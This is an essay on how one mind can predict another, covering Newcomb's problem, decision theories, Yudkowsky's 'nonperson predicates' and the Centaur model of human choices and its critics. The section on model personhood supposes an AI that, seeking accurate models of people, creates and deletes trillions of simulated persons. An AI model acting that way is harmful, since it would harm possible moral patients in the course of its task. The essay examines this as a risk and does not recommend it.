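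A predictor can also skip the steps of someone's reasoning if only the result matters. A pupil might add up the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time. Her teacher can predict the total, 5,050, by multiplying 100 by 101 and halving the product. The teacher still has to reason about the same subject as the pupil, as Heal's argument requires.

Reasoning correctly about a problem isn't enough to predict the answer of someone who makes mistakes. Some children learning subtraction always take the smaller digit from the larger in each column, so they calculate 52 − 38 as 26 instead of 14. To predict this answer, a teacher needs to know that the child uses this rule, and can then apply it without believing it is correct.

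Heal's argument therefore works best for new problems with many possible answers, when the predictor has no record of similar cases. The clearest example is a new proof. Someone who knows only a mathematician's career may be able to predict that she will find one within a year, but they would have to produce the proof themselves to predict what it will be.

### Newcomb's predictor

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a person can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

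Newcomb's problem doesn't require a very accurate predictor. If the predictor is right with probability p whatever the person chooses, people who take one box receive 1,000,000p dollars on average, and people who take both receive 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000 dollars. Taking one box therefore has the higher average payoff whenever p is above 0.5005. A questionnaire about attitudes to risk might be that accurate, since its answers only need to correlate with the choice.

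Predicting every possible chooser almost perfectly is much harder. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has argued that a person could base her choice on anything, such as her favourite colour as a small child, so the predictor would need to know everything about her that might matter and would in effect be simulating her.

This is a good argument against relying on symptoms, but it doesn't show that the predictor has to follow her steps. Suppose she decides to take both boxes only if the millionth binary digit of π is 1, and computes every digit up to that point. The predictor needs the same digit, but it can use the Bailey–Borwein–Plouffe formula to find it without computing the earlier ones. If she can run a copy of the predictor and do the opposite of what it predicts, no method of predicting her will work.

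How the predictor works affects which choice some theories recommend:

- Causal decision theorists take both boxes in either case, because the choice can't change what is already in them.
- Evidential decision theorists take one box if doing so is evidence that it is full. But suppose the prediction depends only on a gene, and the chooser already knows whether she has it. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the box, so she should take both.
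- Functional decision theorists, including Yudkowsky, take one box if the predictor worked out what her decision procedure would produce, and both if it only checked for the gene. A proof about the procedure would count just as much as a simulation of it.

Even a causal decision theorist might take one box if the predictor simulates her in detail. If the simulated chooser has the same experiences as the real one, she can't tell which she is. She may be the simulated one, whose choice determines whether the predictor fills the box. This argument works only if a simulation can have experiences.

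### When is a model of a person a person?

In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), Yudkowsky warns that an AI looking for the most accurate model of the people around it might settle on a simulation detailed enough to be a person. A model of Yudkowsky, if asked whether it was conscious, would say yes for much the same reasons he does. An AI that tested and discarded trillions of such models might create and kill trillions of people.

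Yudkowsky proposes a test for models, a "nonperson predicate", that may return 1 for any model but 0 only if the model is definitely not a person. A test that always returned 1 would never allow a person to be harmed, but it would also forbid every model. The LessWrong commenter bogdan butnaru points out that a useful test has to approve some programs complex enough to model humans acceptably, and that it must not itself run a person while evaluating a program. Yudkowsky had no such test beyond trivial ones.

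He uses an example from astronomy to argue that accurate prediction leads to simulation. Early models of the planets looked little like the solar system. But to explain small deviations in the orbit of Uranus, astronomers had to model the pull of other planets from moment to moment, which led them to discover Neptune. An ellipse would have been enough for a rougher forecast. The example shows that high accuracy can require a detailed model, but not how much accuracy an AI would need about people.

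One objection is that a model could replace a mind's details with abstractions and still give good probabilities for what a person will say. Yudkowsky replies that nobody knows whether this would prevent consciousness, because the abstract parts still interact and the whole system might be sentient. A commenter suggests the AI could reason about a model's general properties without running it, as one can prove what a program will output. Another commenter doubts there is a sharp line and thinks personhood comes in degrees.

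Accurate outputs alone can't show whether a predictor is simulating a person. A recording of Yudkowsky saying that he has subjective experiences predicts one of his answers exactly, but nobody thinks the recording is a person. A model that could answer any question as he would is harder to dismiss, because no lookup table could hold all the answers, but it might still produce them in a very different way than he does.

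If personhood depends on a human-like process, predicting people with shortcuts is safer than simulating them, and a model that forecasts only how someone will vote is probably harmless. If rich enough behaviour is sufficient for personhood, no accurate, general model of an individual is safe, however it works. The philosopher John Searle argued that running a program can't produce a mind, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. On his view, an AI could simulate people in any detail without creating a person.

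### Centaur

The most ambitious recent attempt to predict people uses far less detail than this. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a language model that predicts choices in psychology experiments. They converted the records of 160 experiments, covering about 60,000 participants and 10.7 million choices, into text and trained Meta's Llama 3.1 on it. They adjusted only a set of added weights, with 0.15% as many weights as the original model, and scored only the model's predictions of what the participants did.

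The table shows the typical probability each model gave to the choice a person made, converted from the average losses that Binz and colleagues report. Psychologists designed the specialised models for particular tasks.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the training | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New participants, familiar experiments** | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| **Familiar task with a new story** | 60% | 53% | 54% |
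| **Gambling task with three options** | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| **Logical reasoning** | 19% | 15% | None available |

With new participants, Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. Its largest lead, on the three-option gambling task, is less impressive because the researchers had fitted the specialised model to a two-option task, and that model did little better than guessing.

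Some of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices. For example, a person who has pressed the same button ten times will often press it again, whatever the experiment is about. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu found that Centaur could beat specialised models even without a description of the task. On other tasks, it did worse than those models without the record of earlier choices.

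In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) went further and replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J. On the four tasks they tested, Centaur still predicted the participants' real choices better than the specialised models, but less well than with the original instructions. They conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions.

That conclusion is too strong for a predictor. The text still contained the participant's earlier choices, which she made without ever receiving the false order. After seeing her press other keys, a good predictor should expect her to keep ignoring the order, whereas a simulated participant should obey it. The test shows that Centaur relies on more than the instructions, but it doesn't show that Centaur can't understand them.

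Predicting the next choice from a real person's record is also easier than producing a whole series of choices. Suppose someone plays one slot machine for 50 turns and then, when it stops paying, switches to another for the next 50. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be wrong only once after the first turn. But if the program has to make all the choices itself, it will never switch machines.

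Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, ran Centaur on a task like this, feeding its own choices back into it. In some runs it never adapted when the better machine changed. Untrained Llama predicted the next choice less accurately but adapted more realistically when fed its own choices. The comparison data for this task came from a standard learning model, not from people. But Centaur also differed from real participants on a second gambling task, where it did not reproduce their tendency to explore more when they had more turns left.

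Binz and colleagues had used results from the same gambling task as evidence that Centaur could simulate people. In their runs, Centaur earned about as much as human players and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. The two groups compared different features of its behaviour, so Centaur may match people's total reward without matching how their choices change with the number of turns left.

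Others object to treating Centaur as a model of cognition even where it predicts well. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that Centaur lacks the human mind's most basic limits and behaves implausibly when researchers change an experiment in simple ways. Critics interviewed by O'Grady pointed out that it recalls far more digits than people can and has superhuman reaction times (*Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*, 2025).

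The best evidence that Centaur resembles people internally comes from brain scans. Binz and colleagues trained it only on behaviour, but found that its activations predicted people's brain activity during a decision task better than Llama's did. They made these predictions with linear regression, so, as with a linear probe, the result doesn't show that Centaur itself uses the information the regression extracts.

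A later dataset, with about 208,000 participants, suggests that reasoning well and predicting people are different skills. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports that training language models to be assistants makes them worse at predicting human answers, and that training in step-by-step reasoning reduces their accuracy the most. As with the teacher and the child's subtraction, a model that has learned to avoid human mistakes may also stop expecting them.

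Centaur can still help researchers find explanations. In one experiment, people chose between two products, each with ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simpler model didn't. They found that people sometimes preferred a product with fewer good ratings if a more reliable expert had liked it. They added this to the simpler model by combining a rule that counts good ratings with one that gives more weight to reliable experts. For this task, the resulting short formula fitted the choices as well as Centaur did.
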